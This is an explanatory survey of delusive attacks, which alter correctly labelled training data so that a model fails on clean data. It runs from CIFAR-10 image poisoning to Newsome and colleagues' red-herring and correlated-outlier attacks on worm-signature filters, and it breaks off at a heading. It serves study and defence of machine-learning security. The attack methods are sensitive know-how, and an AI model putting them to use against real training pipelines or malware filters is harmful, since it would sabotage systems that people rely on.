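# Delusive attacks: lowering test accuracy by slightly altering correctly labelled training data

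## Training data, small perturbations and poisoning: the basic ideas

A delusive attack makes small changes to a machine-learning model's training examples, leaving every label correct, so that the trained model does badly on ordinary data. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) demonstrate one in *Better Safe Than Sorry* using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes (cats, frogs, trucks and so on), with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. After training on the original photographs, a ResNet-18, a common type of neural network for images, classified 94.62% of the test photographs correctly. Tao and colleagues then drew one random pattern for each class and added it to every training photograph of that class, changing no colour value by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The labels stayed the same, and a person would hardly notice the change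 to the photographs. After training on the altered photographs, the same type of network classified 10.12% of the test photographs correctly, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

Other perturbations cause similarly large drops in test accuracy on the same dataset and type of network. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reports a fall from 94.77% to 19.93%, and *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports one from 92.11% to 12.77%. Tao and colleagues are concerned for a company that collects training data from public websites and unknown users, some of whom may want its model to fail, while Huang and colleagues are concerned for the people whose photographs such a company collects without asking.

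### Features, labels and loss

A network receives a CIFAR-10 photograph as a list of 3,072 numbers, the red, green and blue values of each of its 32 × 32 pixels. These numbers are the features $x$, and the photograph's class is the label $y$. The network $f$ turns $x$ into a probability for each of the ten classes and predicts the most probable class. The probabilities also depend on the network's parameters $\theta$, millions of numbers that training adjusts.

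The loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how badly a prediction fits the label. For classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 2.3 when it is 0.1 and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Standard training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the training set as small as possible. It does this by gradient descent, which calculates whether a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats these steps many thousands of times.

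What people want from the model, though, is a low loss on examples that played no part in training. Tao and colleagues call this quantity the natural risk:

$$R_{\text{nat}}(f, D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution, the notional source of the examples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so researchers estimate it on a separate test set. They usually report test accuracy, the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly, which is called natural accuracy when the test data are unperturbed. Accuracy is not the same as loss. A model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 can both be right, but their losses are 0.67 and 0.01. Attackers care about accuracy but calculate with the loss, because the loss changes smoothly with the input, while accuracy changes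 only in jumps.

Why should a low training loss promise a low test loss at all? The promise rests on the assumption that training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution. In the opening case it fails. Every training photograph of a cat contains the cat pattern and no test photograph does. Since the pattern alone identifies the class, a network can bring its training loss close to zero with little use of anything that makes a cat look like a cat, and what it has learned is then nearly worthless on the test set. Huang and colleagues make the same observation about class-wise perturbations in general, meaning those that all examples of a class share. (Why a network should prefer the pattern to the cat is a harder matter, on which researchers disagree.)

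NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal attacks on overall accuracy because the damage is so large. This holds only if the learner has clean examples to test the model on. If the learner sets aside a tenth of the collected photographs for testing, those will contain the class patterns too, and the learner should expect a high score even if the model does badly on clean photographs.

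### How small is a small change?

Write $\delta$ for the change to one example, a list of 3,072 numbers like the photograph itself. A norm condenses this list into a single size, and the attacker's budget $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed. Two norms dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, extended to 3,072 dimensions.

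Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore allows a red value of 120 to change to anything from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values can change by up to this amount at once. Huang and colleagues treat changes of this size as imperceptible, and Liu and colleagues follow them. The figure is a convention that Huang and colleagues took from earlier research on attacks against models that have already been trained.

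An ℓ2 budget instead caps the total size of the perturbation and lets the attacker choose how to distribute it. Tao and colleagues also run experiments with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which is enough to change every colour value in a CIFAR-10 photograph by about 2.3 steps, or a single value by half its range. A perturbation that moves every value by the full 8 steps has an ℓ2 norm of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$.

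The conversion matters when comparing results, because accuracy figures for nominally the same attack may come from rather different amounts of change. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) sets its ℓ2 budget at $\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon'$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\epsilon' = 6/255$. For CIFAR-10 this gives about 1.30, or typically 6 steps per value. Liu and colleagues include the same method in their comparison but give its budget as 1, or about 4.6 steps per value.

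### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

The methods for computing such perturbations come from work on adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a trained model misclassifies it. An attacker using adversarial examples alters only the inputs to the trained model, not the training data or the model itself.

The standard way of finding one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field. It is training turned around. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss; PGD holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the example to raise it. One step reads

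$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x \ell(f(x^{t}), y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ gives, for every colour value, the direction in which the loss rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from the original back within that limit.

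Take a budget of 8/255 and seven steps of a fifth of the budget each, the step count and step size that Tao and colleagues use when they train against PGD. Suppose a red value starts at 120 and the loss keeps rising as it increases. It moves to 121.6, 123.2, 124.8, 126.4 and 128, and there the projection holds it for the last two steps. (Tao and colleagues begin from a random point within the budget, so their paths are less tidy.)

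A seven-step search through 3,072 dimensions may miss points with higher loss, so Mądry and colleagues tested PGD by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five examples from each of their two datasets. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were similar, with no outliers. From this, they conjecture that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better than PGD. They acknowledge that a rare, isolated point with a far higher loss could still exist.

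Delusive attacks use PGD in both directions. As written above, PGD produces an error-maximising perturbation, which raises the loss on the correct label. With a minus sign in place of the plus, it produces an error-minimising perturbation, which makes the example easier for the model; Huang and colleagues build their unlearnable examples this way. Both calculations need gradients from a model, but the learner's model does not exist yet when the attacker perturbs the training data. The attacker therefore trains a surrogate model and relies on transfer. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes transfer for adversarial examples, where a perturbation computed on one model often causes errors in another, independently trained model.

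### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the best-known countermeasure to adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues express it in one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attack, which finds the permitted change with the highest loss for each example. The outer part is training, which chooses the parameters so that this worst-case loss is low on average. In practice, the learner runs PGD on each batch of training examples, keeps the correct labels, and takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed examples. The formula relies on the assumption that no change within the budget alters an example's true class. For instance, every image within distance $\epsilon$ of a cat photograph must still show a cat.

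Adversarial training with seven PGD steps takes roughly eight gradient computations per training step, compared with one for standard training. It also usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed data. In the experiments of Tao and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 reached 94.62% accuracy with standard training and 85.18% with adversarial training. They still recommend adversarial training as a defence against delusive attacks, which it was not designed to counter.

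### Where delusive attacks sit among attacks on training data

Security researchers use "poisoning" to mean any attack during the training stage. NIST distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the model's parameters. Delusive attacks are a form of data poisoning that modifies existing examples without adding new ones.

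Attacks on training data also differ in their goals. An availability attack lowers overall accuracy so that the model becomes useless to whoever trained it. Other attacks target particular predictions without lowering overall accuracy. Targeted clean-label poisoning changes the features of some correctly labelled training examples so that the model misclassifies one or a few test inputs that the attacker chose beforehand. A backdoor attack adds a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, to some training examples so that the model later assigns any input with that trigger to a class the attacker chose.

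*Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) expresses the difference between availability and backdoor attacks in symbols. An availability attacker wants $\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x), y)]$ to be high over ordinary data. A backdoor attacker wants $\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x \oplus T), y^{\text{target}})]$ to be low, where $x \oplus T$ is an input with the trigger $T$ and $y^{\text{target}}$ is the attacker's chosen class. The first expression contains no trigger or chosen class, and a delusive attacker needs no access to the model's inputs after training.

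The other main way to classify poisoning attacks is by whether they change labels. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that alter only labels, attacks that alter only features, and attacks that alter both or fabricate whole examples. The simplest label-only attack is label flipping, which gives some training examples wrong labels without changing their features. Attacks that keep the labels correct are called "clean-label". NIST gives the realistic example of a platform that collects malware, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus signatures or some other outside method decides its label.

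Tao and colleagues define the delusive adversary as a clean-label availability attack. Both terms are needed because a clean-label attack can be targeted and an availability attack can change labels. *SAGE* (2026), which classifies poisoning by goal and by treatment of labels, uses three clean-label attacks as its representative cases, and all three are targeted. Label flipping can serve as an availability attack.

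### One technique under several names

These attacks have several names, so readers who search for only one will miss most of the literature. Liu and colleagues list the names in use. Tao and colleagues use "delusive attacks", a term they took from earlier work on classical models. Huang and colleagues introduced "unlearnable examples". Other papers, including *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, use "availability attack" only for attacks with small perturbations and correct labels, although the term also covers label flipping. Zhuoran Liu, Zhengyu Zhao and Martha Larson used "perturbative availability poisons" in 2023. Yuan and Wu used "generalisation attacks" in 2021 because the perturbation destroys the ability to generalise from training data to new data.

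Unlearnable data and availability poisoning use largely the same mathematics. In *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the two as conceptually similar and say they differ mainly in intent, since the owners of unlearnable data perturb it to protect it. They add that the same methods could serve anti-competitive or malicious ends. They also warn against confusing the technique with machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a model after training.

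This reversal makes the papers easy to misread when comparing them. Tao and colleagues call the party that trains the model the "defender", while Huang and colleagues use that word for the party that perturbs the data. Liu and colleagues call the person who trains on scraped photographs the "attacker". A neutral usage names each party by what it does, so the attacker is whoever perturbs the training data and the learner is whoever trains on it, regardless of which is in the right.

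## The first delusive adversary: misleading worm filters with correctly labelled samples

The term "delusive" comes from network security. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) used it in *Paragraph* for an adversary who gives a learner correctly labelled but misleading training data. They were studying filters for internet worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer by exploiting a flaw in server software. They distinguish this adversary, who interferes with what the filter learns, from an elusive one, who disguises worm traffic or spam to get it past an existing filter.

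A worm's author can mislead a filter because the filter has to learn from captured samples of the worm, which the author writes. Most learning algorithms assume that training data come from a neutral source such as nature, or even from a helpful teacher, but Newsome and colleagues describe the teacher in this case as malicious.

### A filter built from what all samples share

Newsome, Karp and Song attacked their own system, which they had introduced in *Polygraph* (2005) to filter polymorphic worms. These worms re-encode themselves so that no two copies look alike. The three had examined more than fifteen software flaws and found that, for nearly all of them, any successful attack must contain certain fixed byte strings, such as network protocol keywords or part of a memory address. Polygraph looks for these strings, using one pool of suspicious traffic and one of innocuous traffic. Its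 simplest algorithm, the conjunction learner, collects every byte string that occurs in all the suspicious samples. This set of strings is the signature, and the filter blocks any traffic that contains the whole set.

With three samples of a worm that attacks the Apache web server, the conjunction learner produced a signature that missed no new copies and wrongly flagged only 0.0024% of ordinary web requests. With two samples, the signature missed every new copy because it included strings that the samples shared by chance, which the learner cannot distinguish from strings the worm needs. More samples fix this when the shared strings are accidental, but an attacker can plant them on purpose. Newsome and colleagues had already outlined such an attack, called "red herring", in 2005, and the 2006 paper developed it in detail.

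### Red herrings

In a red herring attack, the attacker adds byte strings that the worm does not need (spurious features) to the worm samples. Every sample is still a working worm, so the label "worm" is correct.

In the randomised version, the attacker picks α spurious features and includes each one in any given sample with probability $p$. A feature stays in the signature only if all $s$ samples seen so far contain it, which has probability $p^s$, so on average $\alpha p^s$ spurious features remain. The filter catches a new copy only if that copy happens to contain all of them. The expected miss rate is therefore

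$$F[s] = 1 - p^{\,\alpha p^s}$$

If α = 400, $p$ = 0.995 and $s$ = 200, then $p^s$ is about 0.367, which leaves about 147 spurious features in the signature. A new copy contains all 147 with probability $0.995^{147} \approx 0.48$, so the filter misses about 52% of new copies even after 200 correctly labelled examples.

The choice of $p$ involves a trade-off. A high value keeps more spurious features in the signature, but it also makes each new copy more likely to contain them all. With 400 features, the formula gives these miss rates:

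| $p$ | after 10 samples | after 100 | after 200 | after 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | 100% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.995 | 85% | 70% | 52% | 15% |
| 0.999 | 33% | 30% | 28% | 22% |

To find the worst $p$ for a given $s$, take the logarithm of the catch rate, $\alpha p^s \ln p$, and set its derivative with respect to $p$ to zero:

$$\alpha p^{s-1}(s \ln p + 1) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = e^{-1/s}$$

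For 200 samples this is 0.995, the value in the example. At the worst $p$, a share $1/e$ (about 37%) of the spurious features remains regardless of the number of samples, and the miss rate is $1 - e^{-\alpha/(es)}$. The attacker can therefore offset more samples with proportionally more features. Newsome and colleagues checked the formula on samples of a real attack, with 400 two-byte features in padding that the attack needed anyway. The miss rate they measured on 1,000 further samples agreed with the prediction.

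In the dropped red herring attack, the attacker starts by putting all 400 of the same features in every sample, so all 400 enter the signature. The attacker then leaves one out, and the filter misses every new copy until the learner captures one and updates the signature. The attacker then leaves out another. The miss rate stays at 100% until the learner has collected 400 samples, then falls to zero. This does more damage than the randomised attack but requires the attacker to notice when a new signature is in use. The timing doesn't have to be exact, since dropping a feature too early wastes only that feature and dropping it late hardly matters.

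To estimate the harm done by the delay, Newsome and colleagues simulated a worm that tries internet addresses at random, with one million vulnerable computers and a learner that monitors 1,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses. On average, the worm makes 4.3 million attempts between one captured sample and the next. If the filter stops none of them, about one in a thousand of the remaining vulnerable computers becomes infected in that time. An ordinary polymorphic worm infected 4,990 computers (0.5%, misprinted in the paper as .0499%) before the learner had the five samples it was assumed to need. The randomised attack with $p$ = 0.999 raised the total to 305,000 (30.5%), and the dropped attack to 330,000 (33.0%).

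The last figure follows almost directly from the set-up, since 400 useless signatures leave $0.999^{400}$, or 67%, of the computers uninfected. By the same calculation, 800 features would leave about 55% infected. The simulation also favours the learner, because it assumes that every new signature reaches all computers instantly.

Sorting suspicious samples into clusters and generating a signature for each does not help Polygraph, because samples in a smaller cluster share at least as many spurious features. The signatures therefore become more specific and miss more copies of the worm. Hamsa, a rival system, did better against the randomised attack because it stops adding strings once a signature causes few enough false alarms. With 400 features and $p$ = 0.995, Hamsa missed 5% of new copies after 100 samples, while Polygraph missed 70%.

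### Making worms and ordinary traffic inseparable

Polygraph also has a Bayes learner, which does not require every string to be present. It scores each string by dividing the share of worm samples that contain it by the share of innocuous samples that do. To judge new traffic, it multiplies the scores of the strings it finds and compares the result with a threshold. The learner uses the innocuous pool to set this threshold so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate.

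Red herrings fail against this learner. They raise the scores of the samples that contain them, but they do not change the threshold as long as they do not occur in innocuous traffic. When the attacker drops them, the worm's score falls back to its original level, which is still high enough for the filter to catch it. This protection depends on how the learner sets the threshold. If the learner instead chose the highest threshold that still caught every known worm sample, the spurious features would raise that threshold, and the filter could miss the worm once the attacker dropped them.

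The correlated outlier attack instead uses features that do occur in innocuous traffic. The attacker looks for a group of strings that tend to appear together in a small share of ordinary requests, then puts a random selection of them in each worm sample. Suppose there are ten such strings, all ten appear together in 5% of innocuous requests and nowhere else, and each worm sample contains three. Each string then occurs in 30% of worm samples and 5% of innocuous ones, for a score of 6. Suppose also that the strings the worm really needs occur together in one innocuous request in 10,000, which gives them a combined score of 10,000. The totals are:

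$$\text{worm sample: } 6^3 \times 10{,}000 \approx 2.2 \text{ million} \qquad \text{innocuous request with all ten: } 6^{10} \approx 60 \text{ million}$$

Any threshold low enough to catch the worm even once also blocks 5% of legitimate traffic. Newsome and colleagues call this an inseparability attack. Unlike red herrings, which only delay the learner, it works no matter how many samples the learner collects.

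The attacker has to guess how often the strings occur in an innocuous pool that only the learner can see. Newsome and colleagues calculate that the attack still works when this guess is far off. They suggest that a spammer could do the same to a Bayesian spam filter with words typical of job offers, so that the user would have to choose between receiving spam and losing job offers.

The two classes are inseparable only for this kind of scoring. In the example, a rule that looked only for the strings the worm needs would still catch every copy, with one false alarm in 10,000. The Bayes learner fails because it treats the ten strings as independent evidence, although they nearly always occur together. Newsome and colleagues think the attack could also work on Bayes learners that don't assume independence, but they show it only for simple Bayes learners.

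### Why a reliable labeller does not help

At about the same time, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, attacked Polygraph in a different way. Their worm sends a harmless fake with each copy of itself, which resembles the worm but lacks the strings that make the attack work. Systems that classify traffic by its source or general appearance still put both in the suspicious pool. Each fake shares random strings with its own worm copy, so Polygraph's clustering pairs the two and produces a signature from the wrong strings. The fake also contains fragments of common web traffic, which mislead the Bayes learner much as the correlated outlier attack does.

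Polygraph's designers had reported that it could handle suspicious pools in which up to 80% of the samples were ordinary traffic. Perdisci and colleagues showed that deliberate noise does more harm. With one fake per worm copy (50% noise), they defeated all three of Polygraph's learners at once in 44% of runs in one set of tests and 20% in another. With two fakes per copy, the rates rose to 62% and 85%.

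Noise injection depends on wrong labels, since the fakes are not worms. Newsome and colleagues point out that a sound labeller would stop it. Such labellers existed. A monitoring tool can run the vulnerable server, watch what each sample does and label it a worm only if it takes control. This test would reject the fakes but accept a worm with red herrings, which is still a worm, so better labelling can defeat noise injection but not a delusive adversary. Perdisci and colleagues had left these tools aside on the grounds that they did not work against worms that attack the operating system itself, and that almost all published systems labelled samples from network traffic alone. This is a fair objection to relying on such tools in 2006, but it does not affect the distinction between the two attacks.

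### Limits that apply to every learner

Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, proved lower bounds on the number of mistakes that an adversary can force any learner to make, even when every label is correct. Polygraph's learners may have been badly designed, but a better design could not avoid these bounds.

In the model used by Venkataraman and colleagues, the true signature consists of $n$ necessary strings. For each one, the adversary creates a "reflecting set" of $r$ strings, the real one and $r - 1$ imitations that the learner cannot tell apart from it. This leaves $r^n$ possible signatures. The learner sees one sample at a time, predicts its label and then learns the correct one. They show that an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make at least $n \log r$ mistakes, and any randomised learner to make half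 as many on average.

A simple strategy explains the logarithm. The adversary presents a sample that contains half the strings in one reflecting set and all the strings in the other sets. This sample is a worm only if the real string is in the half shown. Whatever the learner predicts, some possible signature makes the prediction wrong, and the mistake rules out only about half of the set. The adversary can therefore repeat the step about $\log_2 r$ times for each of the $n$ strings.

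For five necessary strings with 80 imitations each, 400 in all, this comes to about 30 mistakes. The known algorithm Winnow comes close to the general bound, making at most about $n(\log r + \log n)$ mistakes. Learners that must avoid one kind of error do much worse. If the learner may never raise a false alarm, the adversary can force $n(r-1)$ missed worms, or 400 here, the same number of samples that the conjunction learner loses to the dropped red herring attack. If it may never miss a worm, the adversary can force $r^n - 1$ false alarms, or about 3.5 billion. A worm sample carries much more information about the signature than an innocuous one does.

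The bounds weaken when the necessary strings rarely occur together in normal traffic. If at most half of them do, the bound for learners that use a weighted sum of features falls to $\log_2 r$, about six mistakes in the example. The total number of mistakes is finite in each case because the true signature stays fixed and the learner keeps receiving corrected labels. Without either condition, the learner might never converge.

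Theorists still study adversaries who supply correctly labelled data. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) considers a learner that may decline to predict while an adversary inserts chosen examples among ordinary ones. Given the distribution of the ordinary examples, the learner can keep its total error over $T$ rounds to the order of $\log T$. The paper proves that without it, the adversary can force the error up to the order of $\sqrt{T}$, even for some very simple classification problems.

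### From byte strings to photographs

The main lesson, that correct labels do not make training data safe, also applies to deep networks. Tao and colleagues, who took the term and the basic definition from the 2006 work, note that perturbed photographs are harmful even if experts label them correctly. The red herring also closely resembles the class patterns added to CIFAR-10 photographs, since both give the learner a shortcut, which is researchers' term for a cue that predicts the label in training and is missing later.

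The formulas describe a learner that keeps or discards each string by an exact rule, and no comparable formula predicts the test accuracy of a deep network. The worm's author also controls the samples that the filter receives after training, which most later attackers cannot do. A red herring works because the attacker can leave it out of those later samples. But the worm filter keeps learning from new samples, while the image classifier in the experiments of Tao and colleagues trains only once, on the data the attacker has altered.

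The largest difference is in what the attacker may change. A worm's author can add any number of byte strings as long as the worm still works, and the altered sample need not resemble the original. *Paragraph* therefore contains no budget ε and no measure of distance. Later definitions limit the change. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022), for example, describes delusive attacks as manipulating the training data "imperceptibly". Tao and colleagues credit Feng and colleagues with first showing that attacks within a small budget can work against deep networks.

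## The worst training set within a distance ball: the formal definition

Tao and colleagues supply the budget and the measure of distance that the worm papers lack. They start from a game between attacker and learner, which they took from Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), who had described it in *Learning to Confuse*:

1. Chance draws $n$ examples from the distribution $D$. These are the clean training set.
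2. The attacker replaces the features $x$ of some or all of them with new features $x'$, keeping $\Delta(x, x') \le \epsilon$ and leaving every label as it was.
3. The learner trains a model on the result.
4. The model incurs its natural risk on $D$, the clean distribution.

The attacker aims to raise this risk, which the learner tries to keep low. $\Delta$ can be any measure of distance between two inputs, such as the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm of their difference.

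Tao and colleagues formalize the game by replacing the two training sets with two distributions, $D$ for clean data and $\hat D$ for perturbed data. Most learners shuffle their examples, so only the mix of examples affects what they learn. The limit on the attacker becomes a limit on how far $\hat D$ may lie from $D$.

### The distance between two distributions

The first ingredient is a cost for turning one labelled example $z = (x, y)$ into another, $z' = (x', y')$:

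$$c(z, z') = \Delta(x, x') + \infty \cdot \mathbf{1}\{y \ne y'\}$$

The last factor is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree. The formula therefore gives the distance between the images for two cat photographs, and infinity for a cat and a truck, however similar the pictures are.

The second ingredient is a pairing of old examples with new ones that uses each exactly once. (For distributions, mathematicians pair up probability instead of single examples and call the result a coupling, $\pi$.) The ∞-Wasserstein distance is the cost of the most expensive pair, under the pairing that makes this cost as low as possible:

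$$W_\infty(D, \hat D) = \inf_{\pi}\; \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(z,z')\sim\pi} c(z, z')$$

The "ess sup" is the largest cost among the pairs, ignoring any that have probability zero. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) states the condition more simply: the distance is at most ε exactly when some pairing leaves no pair further apart than ε. The ∞-Wasserstein ball around $D$ contains every distribution that meets this condition. Because the distance is based on the best pairing, it is zero if an attacker only swaps two cat photographs, which leaves the distribution unchanged.

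Other Wasserstein distances average the costs instead of taking the largest. The distance of order $p$ raises each cost to the power $p$, averages the results, and takes the $p$-th root. Suppose 100 examples of one class are at the same point and the attacker moves one of them by 10 units. The distance is 0.1 for $p = 1$, 1 for $p = 2$ and 6.3 for $p = 10$, and it approaches 10 as $p$ grows. A ball with $p = 1$ would therefore let the attacker change a few examples beyond recognition as long as the average change stayed small. With $p = \infty$, the ball's radius limits the change to each example separately.

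Tao and colleagues also made this choice because the highest average loss over an ∞-Wasserstein ball equals the average of the highest losses around the individual examples, which adversarial training minimises. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a 2024 survey, shows the general result they rely on.

### The two-level problem

With the ball in place, Tao and colleagues define the attacker's task as

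$$\max_{\hat D \,\in\, B_{W_\infty}(D,\,\epsilon)} R_{\text{nat}}(f_{\hat D}, D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_{\hat D} = \arg\min_f R_{\text{nat}}(f, \hat D)$$

The constraint on the right is the inner problem, in which the learner picks the model with the lowest average loss on the perturbed data. In the outer problem, the attacker searches the ball for the training distribution whose model does worst on clean data. Economists call this a Stackelberg game because the attacker moves first and takes the learner's best reply into account.

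Under this definition, the attacker cannot change labels or class proportions, since moving even 0.1% of the examples from cat to truck would make the distance infinite. Pydi and Jog write the same restriction as a separate ball for each class, with the share of each class fixed. The attacker also cannot add or delete examples, because each new example must be matched to an original one.

The attacker may move every example by up to ε, and nothing limits the share of examples changed. Leaving some examples unchanged does not allow larger changes to the others. Much of the poisoning literature instead limits the number of poisoned examples. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) studies an attacker who adds new examples to a clean training set, and it uses ε for the number of added examples as a fraction of that set. An ε of 0.03 in that paper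 means that the attacker adds 3% as many examples as the clean set contains, whereas in a paper on delusive attacks it means that each example may move by a distance of up to 0.03.

### A threshold in one dimension

In a case simple enough to solve by hand, each input is a single number. Half of the examples are labelled negative and spread evenly over [−1, 0), and the other half are labelled positive and spread evenly over (0, 1]. The learner picks a threshold $t$, predicts "positive" for everything above it, and counts mistakes as its loss. On clean data, $t = 0$ makes no mistakes. Any other threshold misclassifies the examples between 0 and $t$, which make up $|t|/2$ of the total.

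Let ε = 0.1, and let the attacker add 0.1 to every example. The negatives now fill [−0.9, 0.1) and the positives fill (0.1, 1.1]. Only $t = 0.1$ separates them, so the learner chooses it, with zero training error. On clean data, this threshold misclassifies the positives between 0 and 0.1, so the test error is 5%.

The attacker cannot force a test error above 5%. No negative example can end up above 0.1, so raising the threshold beyond 0.1 never corrects a training mistake and may add some. Lowering it below −0.1 has the same effect, because no positive example can end up there. At least one of the thresholds with the fewest training mistakes therefore lies between −0.1 and 0.1, where the test error is at most 5%.

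The attack that makes the training data hardest to fit is not necessarily the most harmful. Suppose the attacker adds 0.1 to the negatives and subtracts 0.1 from the positives. The classes now overlap between −0.1 and 0.1, and every threshold in that range makes 10% training errors, the most the attacker can cause. But a learner that picks the middle of the range keeps $t = 0$ and makes no test errors. The attack that left the training data perfectly separable was more harmful. More generally, Lu and colleagues point out that the attacker and learner are not playing a zero-sum game, since the learner's loss is measured on the poisoned data and the attacker's gain on clean data.

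The example also shows that the attack's effect depends heavily on the type of ball. If the budget of 0.1 limited only the average movement, the attacker could push all positives below 0.6 to just above 0.6, which takes an average movement of 0.09 over the whole dataset. Moving the negatives closest to zero, 1% of all examples, to just below 0.6 would add about 0.006. The only threshold that fits the altered data would then be 0.6, and the test error would be 30%.

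Within the ∞-Wasserstein ball, small shifts alone have little effect in one dimension because the boundary moves no further than the examples do. But photographs have thousands of dimensions, and small shifts in many of them can add up.

### Why the problem is intractable for deep networks

A real attacker has $n$ examples, not a distribution, and chooses one perturbation $\delta_i$ for each. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, write the problem in this form:

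$$\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f_{\theta(\delta)}(x), y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i), y_i)$$

This is slightly narrower than the ball around the $n$ examples, as Tao and colleagues note in their appendix. The ball also contains distributions that split an example, moving half of its weight one way and half the other. The attacker cannot compute the average over $D$ either, so it has to be estimated from clean examples. Feng and colleagues use the original training set for this.

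For CIFAR-10, the attacker has to choose 50,000 × 3,072 numbers, about 154 million. The size alone is not the obstacle, since training a network also means choosing millions of numbers by gradient descent. The trouble is the gradient. When PGD looks for an adversarial example, the loss depends directly on the colour values that PGD is adjusting. Here, the loss on clean data contains no $\delta$ at all. The perturbations affect it only by changing the parameters that training arrives at, so an attacker who holds the parameters fixed gets a gradient of zero. Lu and colleagues use the chain rule to separate the two effects:

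$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \delta} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta}\cdot\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial \delta}$$

The first factor is easy to compute. The second describes how the finished network would have differed if one colour value in one training photograph had been slightly higher.

One way to find the worst training set is to record the entire training run and calculate derivatives backwards through it. Fowl and colleagues explain that this has to be done for every step of the outer problem. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Tao and colleagues, training makes 150 passes through the data in batches of 128, or more than 57,000 parameter updates. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so storing them after every update would take about 2.5 terabytes, before counting any intermediate results. The attacker then takes one small step, which changes the perturbed data, and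 training has to start again.

The alternative is to look only at the end of training. The gradient of the training loss is zero at a minimum, and it must stay zero as $\delta$ changes. The attacker can use this condition to calculate how $\theta$ responds, but doing so involves inverting the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For a network with 11 million parameters, this matrix has about 120 trillion entries. It may also have no inverse, because a network with more parameters than training examples usually has a surface of equally good minima.

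For simple models, the inner problem has an exact solution, which earlier work on poisoning used. For deep networks, researchers approximate the solution, with mixed success. Feng and colleagues train a second network to produce the perturbations, using short simulated training steps instead of complete runs. When Tao and colleagues reran this method on CIFAR-10, it took 7,412 minutes (more than five days) and reduced a ResNet-18's test accuracy to 15.76%. Their own random class patterns, which don't involve the two-level problem, took six seconds and reduced it to 10.12%.

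Better solvers have narrowed the gap without closing it. Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, compared four of them on CIFAR-10, computing the perturbations against a small convolutional network:

| Method | Time | Accuracy of the small network | Accuracy of a ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 86.89% | 92.36% |
| stocBiO | 6.7 h | 75.13% | 84.92% |
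| AID-CG | 11.5 h | 57.32% | 78.23% |
| BOME | 2.2 h | 26.34% | 48.09% |
| AID-KFAC (their own) | 3.8 h | 22.96% | 42.33% |
| Error-minimising perturbations | under 0.5 h | 21.83% | 32.71% |

The last row is a heuristic that replaces the two-level problem with an easier one. An exact solution for a given learner would do at least as much damage as any heuristic with the same budget, so the solvers must not have found one. They also search only the perturbations that a generator network can produce. Published attacks on deep networks therefore give a lower bound on the possible damage, and nobody has calculated the maximum.

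### Hard cases

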